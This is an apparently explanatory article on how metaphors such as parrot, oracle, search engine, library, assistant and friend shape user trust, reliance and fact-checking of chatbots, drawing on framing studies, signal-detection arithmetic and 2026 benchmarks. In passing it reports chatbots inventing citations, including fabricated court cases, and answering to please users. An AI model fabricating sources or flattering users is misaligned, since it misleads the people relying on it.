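# How everyday metaphors for chatbots affect trust, reliance and fact-checking

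## Metaphor, trust and calibration: the basic ideas

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to people in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Few users know how such a system works, and people who try to explain it usually compare the chatbot to something familiar, such as a parrot, an oracle, a search engine, a tool, an assistant or a friend. Researchers in psychology, linguistics and human-computer interaction have asked whether these comparisons affect the people who hear them. A comparison might change what someone believes about a chatbot, how much they say they trust it, or how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones. One of these outcomes can change without the others, so researchers cannot measure one and infer the rest.

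An LLM writes an answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it computes how likely each possible option is, given the question and the text so far, and picks one of the likelier options. Developers also train the model on feedback about which answers are good, and many chatbots can search the web or work through a problem at length before they reply. These methods make right answers more common but don't guarantee them, because a false sentence can be just as plausible a continuation as a true one, and just as well written.

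Users nevertheless take smooth, grammatical, relevant text as a sign that a chatbot is intelligent and reliable, according to Gulati and Oliver (2026). Their short paper, *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, puts fluency first among the things that lead people to trust chatbots. It argues from existing research, without a new experiment, and ends by recommending another metaphor, the chatbot as a skilled salesperson. Whether a new metaphor could help depends on how metaphors affect people's reasoning in general.

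### How a metaphor carries inferences

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that metaphor is a way of thinking as well as talking. Their conceptual metaphor theory holds that people understand an abstract or unfamiliar thing (the target) through a concrete and familiar one (the source) by matching parts of the source to parts of the target. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* gives the standard example of life as a journey, in which choices are branching paths and difficulties are obstacles on the road.

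The matching lets people draw conclusions that no speaker has stated. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) compares two ways of talking about an economy in trouble. Someone who hears of an "economic storm" may conclude that the trouble was beyond anyone's control, like the weather, while someone who hears of a "debt virus" may conclude that politicians could cure it. Listeners base these conclusions on what they know about storms and illnesses, and they tend to overlook features of the economy that have no counterpart in the source.

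Metaphors can also affect how people reason about technical subjects. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, cite earlier work in which people reasoned differently about electricity depending on whether they pictured flowing water or a teeming crowd. Similarly, a person who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of search engine may assume that every answer is based on a web page, though nobody told them so.

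### Crime as a beast, crime as a virus

In the best-known test of the theory, Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison, and gave it to 485 students. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, while the other half read that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

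The predictions came from a separate survey of 28 people, who wanted to hunt down a literal beast and cage or kill it, but to find the source of a literal virus and stop it spreading. The students' advice about crime differed in the predicted direction. Enforcement (more police, more jails, harsher penalties) was proposed by 74% of those who had read about a beast and 56% of those who had read about a virus. The rest proposed social reform. When the researchers asked which part of the report had influenced them most, the great majority cited the statistics, and only 3% cited the metaphor.

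Four further online experiments narrowed down the cause. When the reports differed only in whether the opening sentence used "beast" or "virus", 71% of those who read "beast" proposed enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". Seeing the word before reading the report did not have the same effect. People who supplied a synonym for one of the two words, and then read a report without the metaphor, proposed enforcement at nearly the same rate whichever word they had seen (64% and 65%). In another version, readers chose one issue to investigate before giving any advice. Of those who had read about a beast, 40% chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of those who had read about a virus, so the metaphor seemed to affect what people looked for as well as what they concluded.

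The difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that readers use a metaphor to organise what they read after it. If they are right, a comparison that someone hears before first opening a chatbot should have more effect than one they hear after the conversation.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) tried to repeat the result but had two main objections to the original design. It had no neutral version of the report, so it was unclear whether the beast metaphor pushed people towards enforcement or the virus metaphor pushed them away from it. The supposedly one-word version also contained many other figures of speech, such as "defense systems have weakened", that could have reinforced the metaphor. The researchers therefore added a plain version ("Crime is a problem"),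 wrote reports without the supporting phrases, and in two experiments asked people for their policy preferences before reading as well as after.

Steen and colleagues ran one experiment in Dutch with 253 people and three in the United States with 259, 252 and 1,026. The metaphor made no difference in any of them. On a scale from 0 (both top choices are reform measures) to 2 (both are enforcement measures), the averages in the largest experiment were 1.05 when crime was called a beast, 1.09 when it was called a virus and 1.10 when it was simply called a problem. Reading about crime at all did move people towards enforcement. In the Dutch experiment, the average rose from 1.16 before reading to 1.44 afterwards, whatever the wording. The researchers acknowledge that their three smaller experiments could easily have missed a small effect, which is why they ran the large one.

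In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that the scoring was out of date. One of the five policies participants had ranked was to develop neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach. In 2011 people rated this policy 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but a new sample in 2014 rated it 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it from enforcement to reform and pooled the comparable groups from Steen's largest experiment with a new experiment. With the new scoring, 34.0% of the people who read about a beast chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read about a virus.

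Under the old scoring, however, the same pooled data pointed in the opposite direction. A separate survey did justify the change, but an effect is fragile if its direction depends on how one of five options is classified. The better evidence in the reply comes from a new experiment that left out the disputed option. Its 521 participants chose between more street patrols and school reform, and 61.0% of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus group. That gap is less than half the size of the original and only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .039).

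A German version left the question largely unresolved. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 students and graduates and reported a successful replication. About a quarter of the answers mixed reform and enforcement equally. Without those answers, the beast group proposed enforcement more often (p = .034, on a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference only in the predicted direction). When they were included, as in the original analysis, the difference was not significant.

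One paragraph about crime in Addison cannot settle how much metaphors sway opinion in general. Brugman and colleagues pooled 91 experiments on political metaphors, with 34,783 participants, each of which compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one. They included Steen's four experiments but not the 2011 crime study, which had no non-metaphorical version. The average effect was small, at d = 0.11, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If you pick at random one person who read the metaphor and one who did not, the chance that the metaphor's reader leans further in its direction is about 53%, where 50% would mean no effect. An older meta-analysis, Sopory and Dillard's *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002), found an effect of similar size, with a correlation of .07 between metaphor and attitude change.

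The average combines effects that differ in ways that matter for chatbots. Metaphorical words on their own had an effect of only 0.04. Messages built around a metaphorical idea, such as news stories that treat an election as a game with winners and losers, had an effect of 0.22, though such stories usually also differ from plain ones in content, which may explain part of the larger effect. Beliefs moved more (0.29) than attitudes (0.10). With only ten studies, the effect on intentions was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and none of the 91 studies measured actual political behaviour. There were also some signs of publication bias, as studies in journals averaged 0.13 and those in dissertations, books and conference papers averaged 0.05, although that gap could be due to chance.

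A metaphor can have a small average effect because it influences some people and not others. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review co-written by Thibodeau, points out that only Democrats and independents responded to the crime metaphors, while Republicans favoured enforcement whichever one they read. Metaphors seem to have little influence on people who already hold firm views on the issue. Familiarity with the subject a metaphor draws on can also matter. In one experiment the review describes, students heard arguments for a new thesis requirement. When the message contained a sports metaphor, only students who liked sports responded to how strong the arguments were.

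It is hard to predict whether this makes metaphors more or less influential for chatbots. Many people have no settled view of what an LLM is, so a metaphor should be able to influence them. But people who use one every day have better evidence from their own experience than any metaphor provides. Based on this literature, the safest expectation is a small effect that is easier to find in beliefs than in behavior. The crime experiments could not show whether a metaphor left people better or worse off, because whether Addison needs more police is a matter of opinion. A chatbot's answer is often right or wrong, so a metaphor that changes how people respond to it can help or harm them.

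### Trust, reliance and calibration

Gulati and Oliver give the common definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects good intentions or behaviour from the other party. Trust between people rests on judgements of ability, benevolence and integrity, while trust in machines rests more on expected performance. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) summarises an influential 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, who held that trust in automation depends on what a system does, how it operates and why it was designed. Researchers usually measure trust with self-report questionnaires.

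Reliance is whether people accept, reject or check an answer. It often goes with trust, but someone with a deadline may use an answer they distrust, and someone who trusts a chatbot may still check what it tells them about a medicine. Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Fabes and colleagues note that the older literature on automation calls these misuse and disuse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) links over-reliance to complacency and a belief that the system is superior, and under-reliance to confidence in one's own ability or an aversion to algorithms. A metaphor could plausibly encourage any of these attitudes.

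Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability. A user with coarse calibration might trust a chatbot more to summarise a text than to recall a page number, knowing that it is better at summarising. Finer calibration means noticing when a particular answer within one task looks unreliable.

Coarse calibration, in which a user's overall trust matches a chatbot's overall accuracy, can be perfect and still do little good if the user cannot tell which answers are right. Suppose a chatbot is right 80 times in 100, and a user who knows this accepts 80% of its answers, chosen at random. On average, the user accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and rejects 4 of the 20 wrong ones. That makes 68 good decisions, compared with 80 if the user had accepted every answer.

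### Measuring discrimination

We can describe how a person relies on a chatbot with two numbers. H is the share of the chatbot's right answers that the person accepts, and F is the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts. Over-reliance is F, and under-reliance is 1 − H, the share of right answers that the person doesn't accept. The same person can both over-rely and under-rely, since F depends only on the wrong answers and H only on the right ones.

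Some researchers define the terms differently, which makes results hard to compare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person first decides correctly alone, then sees wrong advice and switches. Such a switch is good evidence that the advice caused the mistake, but measuring it requires a first answer, which someone who asks a chatbot an open question may not have. The measure also gives no information when the person and the AI agree from the start. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines over-reliance as following the AI more often overall than would be best. It separately calculates what people lose by failing to recognize when the AI's answer is better than their own and when it isn't.

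A user can accept fewer wrong answers by becoming warier of everything or by becoming better at spotting errors. This is the important distinction behind that second calculation. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the theory's simplest version to model people who work with an automated aid, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the approach to taking advice from AI.

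Suppose that every answer leaves the user with some impression of how sound it is. Impressions of right answers scatter in a bell curve around one average. Impressions of wrong answers scatter in a bell curve of the same width around a lower average. The two curves overlap, since some wrong answers look good and some right ones look odd. The user accepts every answer whose impression lies above a certain threshold. Discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from H and F:

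d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.35) is about −0.39. A d' of 0 means the user accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones. The value of c is negative when the user tends to accept answers and positive when the user tends to reject them.

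Researchers can therefore estimate d' only if an experiment includes both right and wrong answers. If it includes only wrong ones, they may find that a warning or a new metaphor makes people accept fewer of them, but they cannot know whether people got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones or just became more suspicious of answers in general.

### A worked example

For example, a chatbot might give 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A decision is appropriate if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. A trusting user who accepts 90% of the right answers (H = 0.90) and 70% of the wrong ones (F = 0.70) accepts 72 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones. This user makes 78 appropriate decisions and has a d' of about 0.76.

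Suppose that a metaphor only makes the user more suspicious. H falls to 0.70 and F to 0.50. Over-reliance has dropped by 20 percentage points, so the metaphor would look like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance. But the user now accepts only 56 right answers and rejects 10 wrong ones, for a total of 66 appropriate decisions, 12 fewer than before. Discrimination has also fallen, to about 0.52. Even if discrimination had stayed at 0.76 and only the threshold had moved, the total would have been about 68.

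Suppose instead that the metaphor improves the user's judgement, perhaps by drawing attention to the kinds of claim that chatbots tend to get wrong. H stays at 0.90 while F falls to 0.35. The user accepts 72 right answers and rejects 13 wrong ones, which makes 85 correct decisions and a d' of about 1.67.

| User | H | F | d' | c | Appropriate decisions when 80 of 100 answers are right | Appropriate decisions when 98 of 100 are right |
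|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.76 | −0.90 | 78 | 88.8 |
| Suspicious | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.26 | 66 | 69.6 |
| Discerning | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.67 | −0.45 | 85 | 89.5 |

Even the trusting user, at 78, does slightly worse than someone who accepts all 100 answers, because 8 of the 14 answers the trusting user rejects are right. When users are this poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, rejecting answers does more harm than good.

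The last column shows what happens when the chatbot improves to 98 right answers in 100 and the users keep their habits. (The figures are averages, hence the decimals.) The trusting user now makes 88.8 appropriate decisions and the suspicious user 69.6. The gap between them has grown from 12 decisions to about 19 because there are few wrong answers left to catch and many right ones to reject. The discerning user's advantage over the trusting one shrinks from 7 decisions to less than one. Real users would probably adjust as the chatbot got better, and the remaining errors might be harder to spot, so the column is a better guide to the direction of these changes than to their size.

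*Beyond AI advice* reaches a compatible result with a fuller model that also includes the person's accuracy without help. Readiness to accept the AI's advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can hurt when the person is more accurate. The simple count above leaves out the person's own accuracy, so rejecting a wrong answer counts as a success even if the user replaces it with another wrong one.

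It also treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful, which they often are not. At 80% accuracy, the shift from trusting to suspicious rejects 16 more right answers to catch 4 more wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. At 98% accuracy, the same shift rejects 19.6 more right answers to catch 0.4 more wrong ones, so accepting a wrong answer would have to be more than 49 times as harmful. Accepting a wrong drug dose could do that much harm, but accepting a wrong release date for a film could not. A user who grows suspicious of everything would reject right answers at the same rate on both topics.

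## What parrot, oracle, search engine, tool and friend lead users to expect

A metaphor can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if it gives some idea of which answers are likely to be wrong. If it just makes chatbots sound better or worse in general, it mainly changes how readily users accept any answer. Each common metaphor suggests a source for a chatbot's answers, from which a user could work out what errors to expect and how to look for them. Experiments are needed to show whether people reason this way, but these expectations can already be compared with the chatbots of late 2026.

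### What chatbots get right and wrong in late 2026

Current chatbots search the web, run code and carry out long tasks on a computer. AI systems have written proofs of famous mathematical conjectures in a form that lets a computer check every step. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) describes how the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to find an old language model and install it on a work laptop, and had it running within five minutes. In another window, Claude was rewriting parts of a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found Piper's screenshot of the error message, worked out the cause and fixed it.

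The same systems still make factual errors, and the rate depends heavily on the model and the question. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from autumn 2026, tests models on hard questions in fields such as law, health and software, which they must answer from memory or decline. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined or answered only in part, so it is not the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

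The benchmark also has a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If *a* is the share of questions a model gets right and *h* is its hallucination rate, then:

net score = a − h(1 − a)

Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score (right answers minus wrong ones), 54 out of 100, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it gets about 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 right but has a net score of 46, so it gets about 22 wrong. Because Claude gives more correct answers but also more than four times as many false ones, no single statement about how far to trust "chatbots" can fit both models.

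These rates also change quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0, meaning they were right barely more often than wrong. The newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so models have improved more than the scores show.

Everyday questions are easier, but the errors on them are more varied. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of them by hand (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, 2026). Many answers were accurate, but others gave outdated figures or applied rules from one part of the UK to all of it. Some chatbots also changed their answers from one day to the next. Chatbots have done worse in other tests. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins,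 2026) reports a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which the highest error rate for basic information was 48%.

The table sets out what a user might conclude from each metaphor by taking it at face value.

| Metaphor | Where answers come from | Errors to expect | How to check | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic parrot | Scraps of other people's text, recombined by probability | Fluent nonsense on any subject | Look for the answer elsewhere | The chatbot is far more reliable at some tasks than at others |
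| Oracle | Superhuman knowledge | None, though the user may misread an answer | Think harder about what the answer means | The chatbot can simply be wrong |
| Genie | The power to grant wishes | Results that follow the wording and miss the point | Word the request more carefully | A perfect request can still get a false answer |
| Search engine | Existing web pages | Bad or outdated pages | Open the page and judge who wrote it | The chatbot writes its own sentences |
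| Library | Books by other people | Mistakes and gaps in the collection | Find the original | There may be no original |
| Calculator | Fixed rules | Typing mistakes | Enter the question again | The same question can get different answers |
| Bullshit machine | Whatever sounds convincing | Anything, since right answers are luck | Check every claim that matters | Training and web search make right answers more likely |
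| Assistant | The work of a capable helper | Misunderstandings and oversights | Review the work and ask questions | Nobody answers for the work |
| Friend | Someone who knows you and wishes you well | Tactful omissions and gaps in expertise | Ask another friend, if anyone | Developers train chatbots to please |

### The dispute over the stochastic parrot

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the risks of ever larger language models. "Stochastic" means involving chance. When people talk, they mean to convey something, and they have some idea of what the listener knows and believes. The paper argues that a language model does neither, because its training data contain only the form of language. It defines such a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according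 to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, and they can hardly help looking for it in any text they understand.

Errors are then hard to see. In the paper's example from machine translation, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated "good morning" in a Facebook post as "attack them". Bender (2024), who co-wrote the paper, gives practical advice in the title of a lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*.

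Piper objects that the description fits only the first stage of training. To show what that stage produces, Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an early model that had learned only to continue text. GPT-2 continued with an invented president who had resigned under fire, since on the internet the words after a question are often not the answer. Developers then train chatbots further to follow instructions and prefer accurate answers. Piper thinks that most of the intelligent behaviour comes from this later training, and that calling a chatbot a word-guesser is "highbrow misinformation", meaning statements that are rarely false in their wording but leave readers with a false picture.

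A reader replied in the comments that every chatbot still only predicts the next token (a word or word fragment). The reader argued that further training shifts the probabilities, but that almost all the information was there from the first stage. This correctly describes the output step, but we can infer little from that about what a system can do, because an AI that writes a valid proof of a famous conjecture also writes it one token at a time.

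In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested what they call the strong version of the parrot hypothesis, that surface patterns in text can explain everything a model does. They described invented languages to several models in plain English, without examples. The languages' rules combined rare or unknown features, so familiar word patterns would often lead a model to the wrong output, and a system relying only on those patterns should have failed.

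Zimmerman and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen, collecting 50 outputs from each for every rule. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the instructions, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. These models are all weaker than the best of late 2026, but that hardly affects the argument, because one clear success refutes a claim that something is impossible. Familiar wording still repeatedly led the models to depart from the instructions, and the researchers do not claim that the models have human-like understanding.

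Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* (2026), a post from a critic of the technology, moves away from the parrot metaphor for agentic systems, in which several models act together on a task, and proposes "stochastic flocks" instead. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) focuses on models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model gains information from its own words, which a parrot does not. The paper grants that these models, like parrots, still lack a tie to the truth, but warns that the image of a harmless parrot could weaken the case for regulation.

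Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper, defends the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a name for a mistake in reasoning, which is a better argument than the one about next-token prediction. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they infer that a fluent model is intelligent. Mitchell points out in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026) that this inference is invalid. Mitchell also distinguishes language models from the larger AI systems that contain them and does not call those systems parrots. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) similarly warns that a coherent answer with supporting evidence can look carefully thought out when it came from token completion.

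The other strong argument from defenders of the parrot metaphor is about responsibility. A person who states a fact can be asked to stand by it, but Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that synthetic text enters conversations without anyone being accountable for its truth. Progress in mathematics or coding doesn't solve that problem. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) therefore calls the critique still necessary, but insufficient for the long research reports AI now writes, where the choice of sources and the steps between them also need examining.

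*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay, explains why the two camps so often talk past each other by identifying at least seven separate claims under the label "stochastic parrot". One, that a model is just a table of which words follow which, was true of older systems but is false of LLMs. Another, that apparent reasoning will collapse on unfamiliar problems, gets weaker as models improve. But a third, that a model cannot take responsibility for what it says, is about its place in society, so engineering cannot refute it. The essay criticizes the way critics who lose the argument on one claim can move to another without saying so.

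Some people reject the contrast with humans altogether. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded to the 2021 paper with "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", a line Tyson recalls in *LLM?*. *God, Servant, Master or Friend?* (Pease, Ackerman and Murray-Rust, 2026) makes the point at more length. Some neuroscientists think the brain works by constant prediction, so "it only predicts" is not much of an insult. This does not make a chatbot's claims any more reliable, though it may be a fair reply to someone who thinks prediction is trivial.

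The parrot metaphor is out of date as a description of what current models can do, but it is still a good warning against treating style as evidence. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to accept a particular answer, because it gives the same reason to doubt every answer. Someone who took Bender's lecture title literally would reject Gemini 4 Carbon's 59 right answers along with its 5 wrong ones.

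### Oracles and genies

The oracle metaphor is the opposite of the parrot. In Greek legend, people misunderstood the oracle at Delphi but it was never wrong, so users who see a chatbot as an oracle will blame a strange answer on their question or their own ignorance. Pease and colleagues add that the metaphor implies that knowledge consists of questions with one right answer each. But some of Full Fact's questions concern rules that differ between England and Scotland, so a single confident answer will be wrong for some users.

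The oracle metaphor is more excusable in 2026 than it was in 2021, because AI has since answered questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. But nobody had to take those proofs on faith. A computer checked them line by line, and that check is equally reliable no matter who or what wrote the proof. Most chatbot answers have no such check.

A genie is known for its power rather than for knowledge, as an oracle is. In the stories, it grants a wish exactly as worded, and the person who made the wish regrets it. The metaphor suits chatbots that act for the user, by editing files or booking travel, better than it suits chatbots that answer questions. It encourages the sensible habit of specifying what you want, but also the unsafe assumption that a well-worded request will get a true answer.

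### Search engines, libraries and blurry copies

The comparison with a search engine probably comes more from the interface than from any author. The user types a question into a box and gets an answer, as with Google. Before chatbots could search, the comparison was badly misleading, because the answer had no source page to open. Now it often does, and the habits people learned from search engines, such as opening the link and checking who wrote the page and when, are useful again.

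A search engine shows the page, while a chatbot writes its own account of it, which can be wrong even when the page is sound. The search engine metaphor also implies that errors will go away once somebody publishes a correction. But when Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, it got misinformation both before and after publishing its own fact checks.

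Philosophers have written more about the library metaphor. The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes LLMs as a "cultural technology", like the library or the printing press, which passes on what people have written and has no thoughts of its own. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) calls this view "bibliotechnism" and examines an obvious difficulty with it. A library contains only sentences that someone wrote, but LLMs constantly produce new ones, and it is unclear how these could mean anything if no author meant them.

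They answer that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from human writing. A program might take the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" from a biography, swap in another name at random, and print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever thought this, but the sentence is meaningful, though false, because the name and the grammar both come from human writing. An invented citation may similarly combine the surnames of real researchers with a real journal, even though no such paper was ever published. A user who thinks of the chatbot as a library will look for the original and find that it doesn't exist.

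Lederman and Mahowald think new names are harder to explain if a model is like a library. A model can invent an object, name it and keep using the name correctly, though no text in its training data used that name for that object. They argue that the simplest explanation is that the model has something like intentions, which would make it more like a librarian than a library. They offer this as evidence rather than proof, and their argument depends on the contested philosophical view that a system has beliefs and intentions if assuming so explains its behaviour well.

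The practical difference for users is that a good librarian says "I don't know". Some chatbots now do this fairly well. Gemini 4 Carbon declined or only partly answered more than a third of the benchmark's questions, and Claude Fable 5.1 about a tenth.

In 2025, Gopnik, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans extended the idea of a cultural technology from libraries to markets and bureaucracies, which also organise what many people know. The idea is useful for thinking about where a chatbot's information comes from and who gains from it, but less useful for judging a single doubtful answer. It also fits poorly when a chatbot is carrying out a task.

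The writer Ted Chiang's "blurry JPEG of the web" is one of the few metaphors that could help a user decide which claims to check. A JPEG file saves space by storing an approximation of a picture, and, as Pease and colleagues explain, Chiang's idea is that a model holds an approximation of the internet in the same way. If so, a model should reproduce what thousands of pages repeat more accurately than it reproduces rare details, and the date of a famous battle would be safer to trust than the page number of an obscure article. The metaphor doesn't cover chatbots that look up the original pages, and it doesn't explain how a model could produce a proof that was never on the web.

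### Calculators and tools

A calculator follows fixed rules and gives the same result every time, so the sensible check is to enter the sum again. A chatbot may give a different answer on a second try, as Full Fact's title suggests. Repetition is therefore a better check than the metaphor implies, because when two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, though two answers that agree may both be wrong.

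The comparison to a calculator is partly literal for chatbots that run code. When one writes a short program to work out a mortgage payment, the arithmetic is as dependable as a calculator's, and mistakes are more likely in the choice of formula or interest rate. A user should therefore check the inputs, as with a real calculator, except that the chatbot may have chosen them.

"Tool" is vaguer and mostly concerns control. Pease and colleagues place it at the servant end of a scale that runs through partner and rival to master. They also note that Altman uses it selectively. In 2024 he insisted that AI systems were "tools" and not "creatures", but in February 2026 he answered complaints about the energy used to train an AI by saying that training a human also takes a lot of energy. The word obscures how much a modern chatbot decides for itself once a task is under way. Freire, Nahon and colleagues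 (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set those goals and their limits. This term is more accurate, but few people have everyday experience with an agentic tool that they could apply to chatbots.

### Assistants and friends

Companies present chatbots as assistants, and even ordinary grammar reinforces the idea. Freire and colleagues note that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" presents ChatGPT as a speaker. Once people think of it as an assistant or a companion, they can expect everything from it that they would expect from a human in that role.

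Some of those expectations are useful for getting work done. The Argument's columnist claims that the best way to predict Claude on almost any computer task is to imagine a very smart and motivated person. A user who did so would explain the background, review the draft and ask about anything odd. The comparison is less reliable for predicting errors. A conscientious human assistant who couldn't remember a source would say so rather than invent a volume and page number. A human assistant also tends to improve during a job, while Freire and colleagues cite research in which chatbots became less accurate over long conversations. A human assistant can also be fired for inventing sources, which gives an employer some reason to trust the sources an assistant provides.

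People treated a chatbot as a confidant long before LLMs. In the 1960s, users of Joseph Weizenbaum's simple program ELIZA credited it with understanding and sympathy it lacked, and researchers still call this the ELIZA effect. We usually take a friend's advice because the friend knows us and is on our side. We expect a friend to be kind about our plans, but we don't expect expertise in subjects such as tax law. We seldom check what a friend says because checking would be slightly insulting.

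A modern chatbot meets almost none of the expectations that the word "friend" creates. It may know a great deal about tax law and remember personal details, but its agreeable manner comes partly from training, in which, as Piper describes, developers reward answers that satisfy the user. An answer that confirms what the user hoped therefore deserves more checking than usual, but thinking of the chatbot as a friend encourages less. Gulati and Oliver's comparison to a skilled salesperson is a better guide here, although someone who distrusted every pleasant answer would reject many true ones.

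### One invented citation, four kinds of advice

Suppose a woman who hopes to become pregnant asks a chatbot whether folic acid lowers the risk of spina bifida. The chatbot replies that it does, which is well established. But it cites a trial that does not exist, giving two authors, a journal, a year and page numbers.

If she thinks of the chatbot as an oracle, she accepts both the claim and the citation. She takes the folic acid and comes to no harm, but the fake citation could cause problems if she passes it on to someone who needs a real source.

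If she thinks of the chatbot as a parrot, she disregards the whole reply. She loses only time if she then asks a doctor, but otherwise she has rejected a correct answer that mattered a good deal. If she looks up the trial and can't find it, that will seem to confirm that the reply was worthless, although it isn't evidence about folic acid either way.

The search engine metaphor leads her to look for the page. This is the most useful first step, because a missing trial is easy to discover. But since search engines don't make up their results, she may decide that the link is broken or the article is behind a paywall. If she then searches for the claim instead of the citation, she will soon find health authorities that recommend folic acid.

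Because she thinks of the chatbot as an assistant, she asks it where the reference came from. A chatbot with web access may search, admit the mistake and find a real study. One without it may apologise and generate a second reference the same way it generated the first. Asking works well with a person who remembers doing the work, but with a chatbot she would need to open any reference it offers next.

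None of the four prompts her to check the claim and the citation separately, as she needs to. Separate checks also matter when a chatbot links to real pages, because a real page may not support the claim.

Chatbots still invent citations. Voss (2026) writes in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 cases that did not exist. The count should be treated with some caution because the article's headline figure for Gemini 4 Carbon does not match the 11% that Artificial Analysis publishes. The count also depends on how many lawyers use AI and how hard people look for fabricated citations, so it cannot show whether chatbots invent them more often than before.

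### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

The usual word for such an error, "hallucination", is itself a metaphor. A person who hallucinates normally sees the world as it is but for a while sees something that is not there, so the word makes an error look like a passing fault in a system that otherwise perceives the truth. Pease and colleagues argue that the word makes most sense to people who already think of AI as an oracle. They would like to keep it but drop the disapproval, since a machine for inventing things should sometimes depart from fact. That may be reasonable for a songwriter, but it does not help the woman with the invented trial.

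"Confabulation" comes from neurology, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with false details and believe them. The term places the fault in memory instead of perception, which is closer to what happens when a model without web access completes a reference it has only partly learned. It also helps users decide what to check. Gaps are most likely when the subject is obscure and the question calls for detail, so names, dates, quotations and page numbers need the most checking. Critics can object that this word, too, suggests a mind sincerely trying to remember.

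The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as talk by someone who does not care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT in 2024, and an online course by Bergstrom and West (2025), *Modern-day oracles or bullshit machines?*, contrasts it with the oracle metaphor. On this account, a chatbot produces true and false sentences by the same process, and the true ones are no more honest than the false ones.

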